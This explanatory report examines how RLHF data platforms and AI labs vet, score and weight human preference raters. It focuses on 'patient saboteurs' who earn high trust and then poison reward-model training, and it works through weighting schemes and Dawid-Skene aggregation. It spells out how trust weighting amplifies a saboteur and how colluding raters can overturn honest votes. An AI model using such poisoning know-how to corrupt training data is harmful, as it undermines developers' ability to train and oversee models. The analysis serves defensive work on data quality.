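# Trust scores for human feedback raters and the risk of patient saboteurs

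## What raters do, and what a patient saboteur would be

AI developers pay people to judge what their models write, then use the judgments to train the next versions. These raters are also called annotators, labelers or evaluators. Because the quality of their work varies, a developer or the platform that supplies the workforce may keep a trust score for each rater. The score estimates the rater's reliability from past work and determines how much the rater's judgments count, what the rater is paid or which tasks the rater can access. A patient saboteur would be a rater who works honestly for long enough to earn a high score, then uses it to do harm.

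### From a choice to a trained model

The training method behind this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions rather than only continue a text. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score for quality. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well.

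Raters produce the preference comparisons used to train the reward model. For each comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. On some interfaces, raters also mark how strong their preference is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain choice before training.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer *i* has the score *r<sub>i</sub>* and answer *j* the score *r<sub>j</sub>*, the chance that a rater prefers *i* is

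$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log *P*(chosen > rejected) over all the comparisons.

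The formula doesn't identify the rater, so a false choice enters the sum in the same way as a true one. A false choice has the most effect where the reward model is already right. When the model scores the better answer 2 points higher, a reversed choice pushes on the score difference about seven times as hard as an honest one (0.88 against 0.12). A developer who wants some raters to count more than others has to add a weighting to the formula, and a trust score is one way to do that.

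In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find machine-generated preferences about as good. A small contract for human data costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones, and hopes for most of the improvement at the end.

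Raters' work is hard to check because there is often no answer key. A rater only has to pick the better of the two answers on the screen, and even the better one may be wrong. Honest raters also disagree. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters and between raters and researchers. A developer can therefore learn very little about a rater from one odd choice.

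Developers rely on indirect checks. A gold question is a task whose answer the developer already knows, hidden among ordinary tasks. Redundancy means giving the same item to several raters, so that the others can outvote a bad answer. A trust score condenses a rater's results into one number. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (Dwarakanath, Shrikanth and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where a worker's acceptance rate is based on how many of their past submissions employers accepted. The paper adds that gold questions work only if workers cannot tell them from ordinary tasks, and that they are nearly impossible to write for subjective work. Preference comparisons are only partly subjective, since some pairs have a clearly better answer and many are a matter of taste.

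### Five kinds of bad rater

**Careless raters** mean no harm. They want to get through the work, but make mistakes because they are tired, rushed or badly prepared. Their working conditions explain a good deal of this. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt the time was often too short for accurate work. The quality of one person's work may also vary within a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with the rater's state during annotation, and that the distortion carries through into the trained model. If so, a good rater's answers can get worse for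 innocent reasons, which makes it harder to identify a saboteur by a change in behaviour.

**Biased or dissenting raters** answer sincerely, but from a view that the developer or the majority does not share. Whether they are bad raters depends on what the developer wants raters for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If raters are meant to extend the designers' own judgment, a rater who departs from it has made an error. If they are meant to provide independent evidence about some fact, the same answer may be an observation that the others missed. If they have authority of their own as representatives of the public, the answer is a vote, and marking it down for being unpopular defeats the purpose of asking.

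Scoring these people down has measurable effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings do not express a real preference. When the researchers filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may be better, but this is a large change for quality control to make.

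Even when every rater is honest, someone can change a model's behaviour by choosing who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated this with recorded judgments of chatbot safety. In the main design, each of 104 people judged three of 104 items, and each item had three judges. The simulation compared assignments that ignored past judgments with assignments that used them to steer each item towards people likely to call it unsafe. Every judgment was truthful, and everyone's workload stayed the same. The share of new items that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.64% to 72.37% on one split of the data but only from 0% to 5.02% on another, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the data. A trust score that controls access to tasks also affects who judges what, so it can skew a model in the same way.

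**Raters who cheat for pay** want the money for less work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that paying per example encourages this. Some workers hand the job to a chatbot, and several contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for doing so. Dwarakanath and colleagues cite two earlier studies that put the share of untrustworthy workers on small online tasks at 38% and 43.2%. In the second study, most of these workers were trying to finish as many tasks as possible in the shortest time. Such cheating leaves patterns. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) reports that spammers typically guess at random or give the same answer to every question, and that random guessing is harder to detect. A trust score should work best on raters who cheat for pay, because they want to keep the income and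 a low score can end it.

**Openly hostile raters** want to spoil the result and don't try to look reliable. The best-documented case in crowdsourcing comes from a 2011 contest unrelated to AI training, in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $50,000 for piecing together shredded documents. One team used a crowd of volunteers and did well until a participant began undoing the others' work. The team never finished. Dwarakanath and colleagues report that the saboteur later said he belonged to a rival team and wanted to show how badly crowdsourcing could go wrong. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*, a journalist's account of the search for him, describes a mid-level software engineer who did the damage over a couple of nights. Nothing in the story suggests that he built up trust first, and the contest's design apparently did not require it. A system that gave newcomers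 little influence would have limited the damage.

**Patiently hostile raters** want to do the same damage and are willing to work for it. Dwarakanath and colleagues describe a malicious worker who "legitimately builds reputation" in order to exploit it later. They list this among the weaknesses of any reputation model, because such models assume that past behaviour is a good guide to future performance. That assumption is reasonable for careless raters and most cheats, whose faults eventually show up in their records. A patient saboteur's record shows no faults until they start giving false answers.

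Even a well-built trust score cannot separate patient saboteurs from honest raters, because both are equally likely to have a spotless record. Evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only when it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose a platform has 1,000 raters, of whom 700 are diligent, 295 are careless or cheating, and 5 are patiently hostile. An excellent trust score removes the 295 but keeps the 5, whose share of the workforce rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. A longer trial period would not change these numbers, though saboteurs would have to do honest work for longer before they could act.

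Researchers recognised fairly early that an adversary might hide. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) gives mathematical models of a simple adversarial worker and a "more evasive" one, who tends to answer easier tasks correctly and those above a certain difficulty wrongly. The experiments covered only the simple adversary. The evasive worker differs from a patient saboteur by mixing honest and false answers within the same period, a tactic known as selective lying, so the worker's record contains some false answers from the start.

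### Evidence that anyone wants to do this

In September 2026, a contractor who had worked on training models for various AI companies told the news site 404 Media that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, "since there are hundreds of other people also rating". Cox (2026) reported the interview in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* and granted the contractor anonymity, so outsiders can't check the account.

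This is admitted sabotage, and it shows that someone paid to improve a model may want to harm it. It differs from patient sabotage because the rater describes no plan in the interview to earn a good record first. Someone who mixes random choices with the worst available ones would probably do poorly on gold questions and often disagree with other raters, so a working trust score should reduce their influence.

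Grievances that could motivate deliberate sabotage are common among raters. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% of the workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, 36% believed they were training it to replace their own, and 74% worried about AI's role in spreading disinformation. Holding such a view is far from acting on it, and the survey results don't include a count of workers who had. TechRadar has also reported on a "poison AI" movement outside the workforce that wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini.

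For an outsider, paying a rater who already has a good record may be more practical than spending months building one. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* describes an experiment in which researchers hired online workers through one task to attack another. Roughly a third were willing to pass on potentially sensitive information from the target task, and higher pay doubled that number. Leaking information is different from giving false ratings, and people may agree to one and not the other. Still, the result suggests that some established raters might accept payment to give false ratings.

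A short search of news reports and research papers found no documented case of a rater who built up trust in order to defect. This is only weak evidence that such raters are rare, because a competent saboteur would look in a company's records like a good rater whose work later declined, and a company that discovered the sabotage would have little reason to publish it.

### Whether weighting helps or hurts

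There is some evidence that a track record helps screen out ordinary bad work. Dwarakanath and colleagues examined 86,160 software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and counted work as untrustworthy if it scored below 75% of the maximum. By that measure, 11.5% of all the work was untrustworthy, compared with 6% of the work by people with a reputation of at least 4.5 out of 5. But reputation correlated only weakly (0.25) with the score on any given job, and software jobs are a poor stand-in for preference comparisons. The figures also describe people who were mostly trying to get paid, so they don't show what someone with another aim would do with a high score.

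How much difference the contractor can make depends on how raters are weighted. With equal weights, one rater among 300 has a third of a percent of the influence. If that rater has ten times the weight of each of the others, the share rises to just over 3%. On an item with three raters, anyone whose weight exceeds that of the other two combined decides the outcome alone. Weighting by track record shifts influence from careless raters, cheats and the openly hostile to those with the best records, who may include a saboteur who built a good record to gain influence. It could therefore lower or raise the overall risk of sabotage.

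## How labs and platforms vet and score raters

A rater's track record can affect the training data in two ways. Under admission, only answers from raters who clear a threshold are used, and those raters all count equally. Under weighting, accepted raters with better records count for more. A patient saboteur would get an ordinary vote on each item under admission but a larger one under weighting. Crowdsourcing platforms have published schemes of both kinds. AI labs have published accounts of how they admit and remove raters, but whether they also weight raters individually can only be inferred.

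Some of the best-documented platforms have closed or changed. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date for permanently shutting Mechanical Turk, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026). Toloka, a similar marketplace, has moved its tasks to another site, according to Mindrift's *Get paid for the tasks shaping AI*, so Toloka's 2023 help pages mostly describe past practice. Appen's system, which began as CrowdFlower and later became Figure Eight, still uses trust scores.

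### Getting in

On Appen, new raters may first have to take a quiz made up entirely of gold questions, which the company calls test questions. The customer sets the minimum accuracy, and raters who fall short aren't paid for the quiz and can't work on that job. According to Appen's *Glossary of Terms*, the accuracy score covers a single job. This limits how much trust a patient saboteur can build, since months of good work on one job don't raise the score on another.

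Mechanical Turk left most testing to its customers, who could set a test with an answer key and admit only workers who scored above a chosen mark. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the company itself verified workers' identities and collected their tax details before they could start. An automatic check usually took a few minutes, and anyone who failed it had to upload a government document. Amazon also held back a new worker's earnings for the first ten days. On CrowdGen, Appen's current site for raters, people enter a six-digit code from an authenticator app before they go on to qualification. The code shows that someone has the right phone, which is weaker evidence than an identity document. Even a perfect identity check would only tie the account to a real person and would not reveal that person's intentions.

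Entry can also be limited. Sacra's interview *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety* mentions a waiting list of 2 million experts at Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI work. A waiting list that long makes an existing account more valuable, both to its owner and to potential buyers.

After entry, a Mechanical Turk worker's main credential was the approval rate, the percentage of submitted tasks that customers accepted. Amazon set it at 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions, because a single rejection would otherwise move the figure too much. A customer whose only requirement was a 95% rate therefore let in every newcomer. To avoid this, Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* page advises customers to require more than 100 approved tasks. Others have recommended minimums of 1,000 to 10,000. Toloka's *Assigning the skill* gives an example with a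 much lower threshold, in which a worker earns the label "Experienced" and access to harder tasks after just over 20 assignments. A saboteur could complete that many in an afternoon, while the larger Mechanical Turk minimums would take many weeks.

One Amazon page defines the approval rate over all the tasks a worker has submitted, while Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* includes only work done for the customer who is hiring. Under the first definition, a worker could earn trust from one customer and abuse it with another. Both definitions give old approvals the same weight as new ones, so someone with 1,000 approvals and no rejections could have 52 tasks rejected before the rate fell below 95%. Workers could also return unwanted tasks without affecting their rating. And since customers decided what to approve, the rate was only as reliable as their checking. A customer would seldom have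 firm grounds for rejecting a preference comparison.

### Checks during the work

Once raters are admitted, Appen mixes test questions with their ordinary work, by default one on each page of items. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job and stresses that they should look exactly like the ordinary items. A rater sees each test question only once and normally has to stop when there are none left, which limits how much of a job one person can do. With ten items to a page and 100 test questions, a rater could complete at most 900 ordinary items. The customer can lift this limit, and has an incentive to do so when the job is urgent.

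Test questions also teach raters. A rater who gets one wrong normally sees the right answer and the reason for it, which reveals that the item was a test. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that hides the answer, so that raters never find out which items were tests. Appen suggests it for customers who worry that raters are sharing the questions with each other. With this setting, honest raters also lose the feedback that would have made them better.

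For subjective work, Appen advises accepting more than one answer to a test question. If the task is to rate the mood of a tweet, both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" may pass. This doesn't work as well for preference comparisons, because there are only two choices and no rater could fail a question that accepts both. The test questions therefore have to use pairs with a clear winner, so the rater's score measures how well they judge easy pairs.

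Toloka called its gold questions control tasks and asked for fewer of them. *How to check Tolokers* sets a minimum of 1% of all tasks. At that rate, a rater who completes 1,000 tasks will meet about ten control tasks, and each mistake will lower their score by about ten percentage points. Ten questions are enough to catch someone who guesses at random, but too few to separate a rater who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time.

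Customers who couldn't keep writing control tasks could instead check raters' answers against each other. If three out of five people gave the same answer, Toloka treated it as probably correct. Its *Majority vote* rule then used each person's share of matching answers to change their score or cut off their access. This rule penalizes raters who honestly disagree with most people, and a saboteur can score well by usually going along with the majority.

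Other checks are meant to catch low effort. Toloka suggested suspending people who did three out of ten assignments faster than a careful worker could, and restricting those who skipped several pages in a row to find easier ones. These rules target raters who cheat for pay, but a patient saboteur doesn't need to rush, at least while building a good record.

### Review by other raters

According to internal documents that Cox obtained, some of OpenAI's contractors review their colleagues' work and, among other things, try to catch them using AI to do it. OpenAI would need such reviewers because of the scale of its projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to one of the documents. In one project, Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, for example for flattering the user too much.

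The reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions call unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including translation tools and the grammar checker Grammarly. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very quickly, but have to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell the person under review what made them suspicious, since this would make AI use easier to hide.

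Keeping the clues secret makes sense because cheats would learn from them, but innocent raters can't answer an accusation without knowing the grounds for it. Secrecy also gives reviewers a lot of discretion. If a company promotes raters to reviewer based on their record, a patient saboteur who got promoted could let bad work through or cast suspicion on good colleagues without having to explain either decision to the raters.

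Most of the listed signs are features of writing, which suggests that the system is weakest when raters only pick one of two answers. The reviewer then has no prose to inspect and little evidence except the rater's speed and choices.

### What a good record earns

Appen weights each rater's answer by that rater's trust score. An answer's confidence is the sum of the trust scores of the raters who chose it, divided by the sum for everyone who responded, and the answer with the highest confidence wins. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives an example in which eight people decide whether a burrito contains beef, chicken or vegetables. The trust scores add up to 4.4703 for beef, 1.8571 for chicken and 0.9231 for vegetables, out of a total of 7.2505, so beef wins with a confidence of 0.6166.

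No trust score can be higher than 1, so the eight people must have split five, two and one, and a plain count would have given beef 0.625. The weights have little effect here because Appen also screens out raters with low accuracy. If the customer requires an accuracy of 70%, for example, the remaining weights run only from 0.7 to 1, and the best rater counts for at most 1.43 times as much as the worst. When three people judge a preference comparison, a rater with a perfect score still loses if the other two both disagree with that rater. The score can break a tie between equal numbers of raters, but a saboteur on this platform would gain much more from being admitted than from having a high score.

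Appen applies the scores somewhat differently when raters mark words in a text. Its *Guide to: Text Annotation Aggregation* describes dividing the sum of the trust scores of those who marked a word by the number of people who worked on the item. Even unanimous raters therefore produce a confidence below 1 if their scores are imperfect, so the confidence partly reflects how good the raters are as well as whether they agree.

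Toloka let customers choose between two methods of combining raters' answers, both described in its *Aggregation of results*. In the first, the customer picked a "skill", a number from 0 to 100 attached to each rater, and raters with higher numbers had more influence on the result. Toloka recommended using the percentage of control tasks answered correctly. The second was the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method that estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together. Toloka recalculated these error rates for each batch of tasks and did not show them to the customer. It warned that the model could return an answer that no rater had given, and worked poorly for raters who had labelled very few items.

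The same skill number could affect more than the final vote. Toloka's *Toloker skills* lists its use in selecting raters, pricing the work and setting the overlap, which is the number of raters given each task. The overlap may matter most for sabotage, because if a customer has fewer raters confirm the answers of highly skilled raters, each of those answers is more likely to be accepted, even if the formula weights all raters equally.

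Some of these records carried over from one customer's project to another. Toloka itself scored raters through *Global skills*, which covered their work on a type of task, such as side-by-side comparisons of videos, across many customers' projects. Toloka reported that using these scores together with the usual checks made labels more accurate and consistent. The scores would also have let a saboteur build a reputation on one customer's harmless videos and use it to get into a more important project. Toloka still ranks raters, now sorting them into three tiers, one of which consists of "AI Tutors" for RLHF, and selects people from the tiers automatically.

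The top rank on Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the Masters qualification. Workers could not apply for it; Amazon chose them using statistical models of their approval rates, length of service and variety of work, and could withdraw the qualification if their performance declined. Amazon charged customers extra to hire Masters. CloudResearch, which helps researchers recruit online participants, puts the surcharge at 5% and sees no evidence that Masters are worth it for basic surveys.

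A good record usually means more money too. Toloka urged customers to pay skilled raters more, and Amazon let its customers pay bonuses. TIME reported that workers who labelled text for OpenAI at the outsourcing company Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. For many raters, though, the main reward is having work. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of the US data workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid when there were none. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, DataAnnotation promises work to those who do well on its long-running projects.

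Raters who get more work also have more influence. If two raters have equal weight on every item but one has access to ten times as many items, that rater supplies ten times as many preference comparisons, and the reward model learns ten times as much from them. A company can therefore truthfully say that it weights all its raters equally while giving the most trusted ones most of the influence.

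### Losing access

Appen removes raters as soon as their accuracy falls below the customer's minimum. By default, it also discards all their work on the job (Appen, *Guide To: Test Question Settings*) and collects replacement answers from raters above the threshold (Appen, *Quality Management*). If this catches a saboteur in time, it removes their false answers along with their honest ones. An honest rater who has a bad day gets the same penalty. Raters can contest a test question they think is unfair. If the customer corrects or withdraws it, Appen recalculates their scores and lets them back in.

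Toloka was less thorough. Banning a rater stopped them from taking new tasks, but their old answers stayed in the database and could reach the final dataset. Customers could pay extra to have the work redone. On Mechanical Turk, customers could block workers whose work they repeatedly rejected, as Amazon suggests in its guidance on managing workers.

The OpenAI contractors whom Cox interviewed described dismissals for using AI. One said it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and that reviewers had caught many people. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Contractors post suspicious examples in advice channels to ask whether AI wrote them, and one source said the answer is usually yes. Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI.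 Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed using them. The statement does not cover the ratings those people have already submitted. If those ratings stay in the training data, removing the person only prevents further harm.

### Whether approval ratings predict quality

In an early study, *Reputation as a Sufficient Condition for Data Quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti compared survey answers from workers with approval rates above and below 95%. Workers above 95% rarely failed attention checks and gave more reliable answers. The researchers concluded that choosing workers by reputation could be enough to get good data without attention checks.

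Later results were worse. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research*, found poor data on Mechanical Turk even after they filtered for reputation, while Prolific and CloudResearch did well. A founder of Prolific co-wrote the paper, so the comparison between platforms deserves some caution. CloudResearch, which also sells an alternative to Mechanical Turk, argues that Mechanical Turk's reputation system is broken. TechSpot cites a 2023 study in which 46% of the workers used generative AI for their tasks. Customers who don't notice this will keep approving the work, so the workers' ratings will stay high.

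These were mostly tests of attention and effort on surveys and other small tasks. They are relevant to detecting careless raters and cheats, but even there a high rating seems to have become less useful as nearly everyone acquired one. None of them measured whether a highly rated worker was less likely to give a false answer on purpose. In a broader review of 257 papers, *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) concluded that the platforms of the time could not reliably control quality or defend themselves against cheating and manipulation.

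### What AI labs have disclosed

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies of their own. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and a writing score of 6 out of 7, though they treated these as soft cut-offs. To save money, they then gave most comparisons to only one contractor each. Nobody could outvote a false answer on those comparisons, so passing the entry test gave a contractor a lot of influence even without extra weight.

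Anthropic began with Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the Masters qualification. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that about 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations with the model were, rather than by how often the workers agreed with the researchers' preferences. Each of the 20 supplied about 4% of the data on average, twelve times what each rater would supply if 300 shared the work equally. They had this influence because they did more of the work, not because a formula gave their ratings more weight.

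*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests that Meta used to select raters, covering language skills, judgment on sensitive topics, ranking and writing. To pass the second test, applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. Like OpenAI's screening, this measures whether applicants can work out what the developer wants and supply it, which a capable saboteur could do as well as anyone.

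More recent disclosures give less detail. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic writes that workers on outside data platforms choose between answers and test the models for safety. It commits to using platforms that offer fair pay and safe working conditions, but does not explain how it or the platforms score the workers.

The public record therefore shows labs controlling who rates for them through entry tests, selection of favoured workers, review and dismissal. It does not show a lab weighting a rater's preference comparisons by a trust score. Some lab has probably tried this, because labs track who produced each label and the methods are well known. A lab may also be weighting raters without having decided to, if it buys finished labels from a platform that, like Appen, uses trust scores to combine raters' answers.

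## Turning a track record into a weight

The simplest way to combine several raters' answers is a majority vote, which ignores their track records. It works well if raters make their mistakes independently. Three raters who each pick the better answer 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78% of the time, and five such raters reach it 84% of the time. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that the majority verdict converges on the truth as the number of raters grows, provided that their average accuracy is better than chance. But developers pay for every judgment and often buy only a few per item. Giving better raters more weight can make the verdict from those few judgments more accurate.

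### The best weight when accuracy is known

Suppose a question has two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and a platform knows the probability *p* that each rater is right. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best rule for this case in 1982. Each rater's vote gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. This weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. A rater with an accuracy of 0.95 is right 19 times for every time they are wrong, so their vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 19. Votes from independent raters multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

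The rater with a score of 0.95 gets a weight of 2.94. A rater with a score of 0.70 gets 0.85, so three of them have a combined weight of 2.54 and the one better rater outvotes them. If the scores are accurate, this is the right decision, since the lone rater will be correct in about 60% of such disagreements. If the platform caps scores at 0.90, the top weight falls to 2.20 and the three outvote the one.

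When all raters are equally accurate, they get equal weights and the rule becomes a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows this while deriving the same weights for combining AI models' answers. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) accordingly measures reliability on a scale from −1 to 1. A rater who is right 5% of the time is as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, because the platform can reverse the first rater's answers.

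The proof assumes that a rater is equally likely to be right on every item. A saboteur violates this assumption by choosing when to be wrong. The table below gives the share of correct verdicts when one rater with a score of 0.95 and three with scores of 0.70 judge the same items.

| How the platform weights the four raters | Correct if all four are honest | Correct if the top rater lies every time |
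|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 95% | 0% |
| Log-odds, with scores capped at 0.90 | 94% | 34% |
| Equal votes, with ties settled by a coin toss | 86% | 56% |

With uncapped weights, the top rater decides every item, so the platform gains nothing by asking the others. The cap lets the other three overrule the top rater when they all disagree with that person, but it lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when everyone is honest. On these figures, the cap improves accuracy overall if the top rater deliberately lies on more than about one item in 40. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a saboteur would presumably lie where it does the most damage, which strengthens the case for a cap.

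Appen's method uses each rater's accuracy as the weight, and here it produces the same verdicts as the cap. The three weaker raters together outweigh the top rater, 2.10 to 0.95, but the top rater wins if any one of them agrees.

### When accuracy is only an estimate

A platform has to estimate accuracy from a limited number of gold questions, so the scores are imprecise. The log-odds formula magnifies errors in high scores because it rises steeply as accuracy approaches 1. A rater who has answered only five gold questions, all correctly, would get an infinite weight.

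Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that no single rule for converting these estimates into decisions is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For short records they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight cannot exceed 0.5, so a rater with a perfect score on five questions no longer automatically outweighs everyone else. In the example, the top rater would have a weight of 0.45 and the other three a combined weight of 0.60. However, a platform using this weight can't make full use of a single outstanding rater. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) warns that log-odds weights can be overconfident when estimated accuracy is near 0 or 1, and adopts a linear weight because it is more stable and performs about as well in practice.

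Berend and Kontorovich also give a Bayesian rule, which starts from an assumption about how accurate raters tend to be and updates it with each result. They prove the rule is optimal under its assumptions, but could not calculate how often it would err. In a simple version, every rater starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. A perfect record then earns a weight of 2.40 after 10 questions, 4.62 after 100 and 6.91 after 1,000. It would take three raters scored 0.70 to outvote the 10-question record, six to outvote the 100-question record and nine to outvote the 1,000-question record.

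A patient saboteur therefore gets diminishing returns from honest work, since doing ten times as much adds only about 2.3 to the weight. The weight still has no upper limit, but a cap of 0.90 would stop it from growing after eight flawless answers.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene model needs no gold questions, because it estimates the answers and the raters' accuracy together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers may disagree about a patient and the truth is unavailable. They called their procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best explain the data. It works as follows:

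1. Guess the answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates to estimate the answers again, giving better raters more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose five raters judge 20 comparisons. Anna and Ben each side with the majority on 18 of them, and the other three on 13 each. On one comparison, Anna and Ben choose the first response and the others choose the second, so the majority vote favours the second. In the next step, Anna and Ben each have an estimated accuracy of 0.90 and a combined weight of 4.39, while the others each have 0.65 and a combined weight of 1.86, so the verdict changes to the first response. This raises Anna's and Ben's scores to 0.95 and lowers the others' to 0.60, which widens the gap for the next round.

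The real model works with probabilities. After the first round, it would put the chance that Anna and Ben are right at 93% and credit each of them with 0.93 of a correct answer. It also accounts for different kinds of error by giving each rater a confusion matrix, a table showing how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says "yes" too readily would be accurate when the true answer is "yes" and inaccurate when it is "no". A simpler version uses one accuracy figure per rater.

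The method has a good record with ordinary raters. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier comparison of methods in which probabilistic models with confusion matrices did best in most settings. The raters in that study varied in quality but did not try to manipulate the result. If Anna and Ben had been lying together on the disputed comparison, the same calculation would have overturned three honest votes. Tahmasebian and colleagues test attacks of this general kind.

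One assumption that matters for sabotage is that, for any given true answer, raters make their errors independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplification of reality. Raters who use the same chatbot violate it because they will make the same mistakes, and the model will count their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

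The model also gives each rater one fixed set of error rates for the whole dataset, so a long honest period can mask a later change in behaviour.

Finally, the pool has to be mostly honest. If you reversed every estimated answer and replaced each rater's accuracy *p* with 1 − *p*, the new estimates would fit the data exactly as well, so you can't tell from the raters' answers alone whether they are good raters or are consistently lying. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ways to resolve this, which are to assume that every rater is right at least half the time, that the average rater is, or that one particular rater is. A few gold questions would serve the same purpose, and are harder for a group of saboteurs to defeat than an assumption about the average rater.

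### Learning trust during training

Several recent methods estimate reliability as part of preference learning itself. TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed for training simulated robots, adds a trust parameter *α<sub>k</sub>* for each rater *k* to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_k(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_i - r_j)}}$$

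If option *i* scores 2 points higher than option *j*, a rater with a trust of 1 should prefer *i* 88% of the time. A rater with a trust of 0 should prefer *i* 50% of the time, so that rater's choices have no effect on the scores. A rater with a trust of −1 should prefer *i* only 12% of the time, and training counts that rater's choice of one option as evidence for the other.

Training starts every rater with a trust of 0.01 and adjusts the trust parameters and the reward model together. A rater's trust rises when their choices match the reward model's ranking and falls when they contradict it. The effects of random choices roughly cancel out. The method needs no gold questions, and raters need not judge the same items, because the shared reward model connects their answers. The researchers found that trust could grow without limit, which left the reward model with almost nothing to learn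 from, so they bounded it between −1 and 1 and rescaled it so that the largest absolute value is always 1.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, this method has a mirror-image solution, because reversing the sign of all the rewards and all the trust parameters leaves every prediction unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues state that the method identifies raters correctly only when most of them are reliable.

In the main experiments, four simulated raters judged separate sets of robot movements. Three always preferred the movement with the higher true reward, and the fourth either always chose the one with the lower reward or chose at random. The baselines were PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally; RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons; and MCP, which blends comparisons to dilute errors. The researchers also trained a robot directly on the true reward to show the best result to expect.

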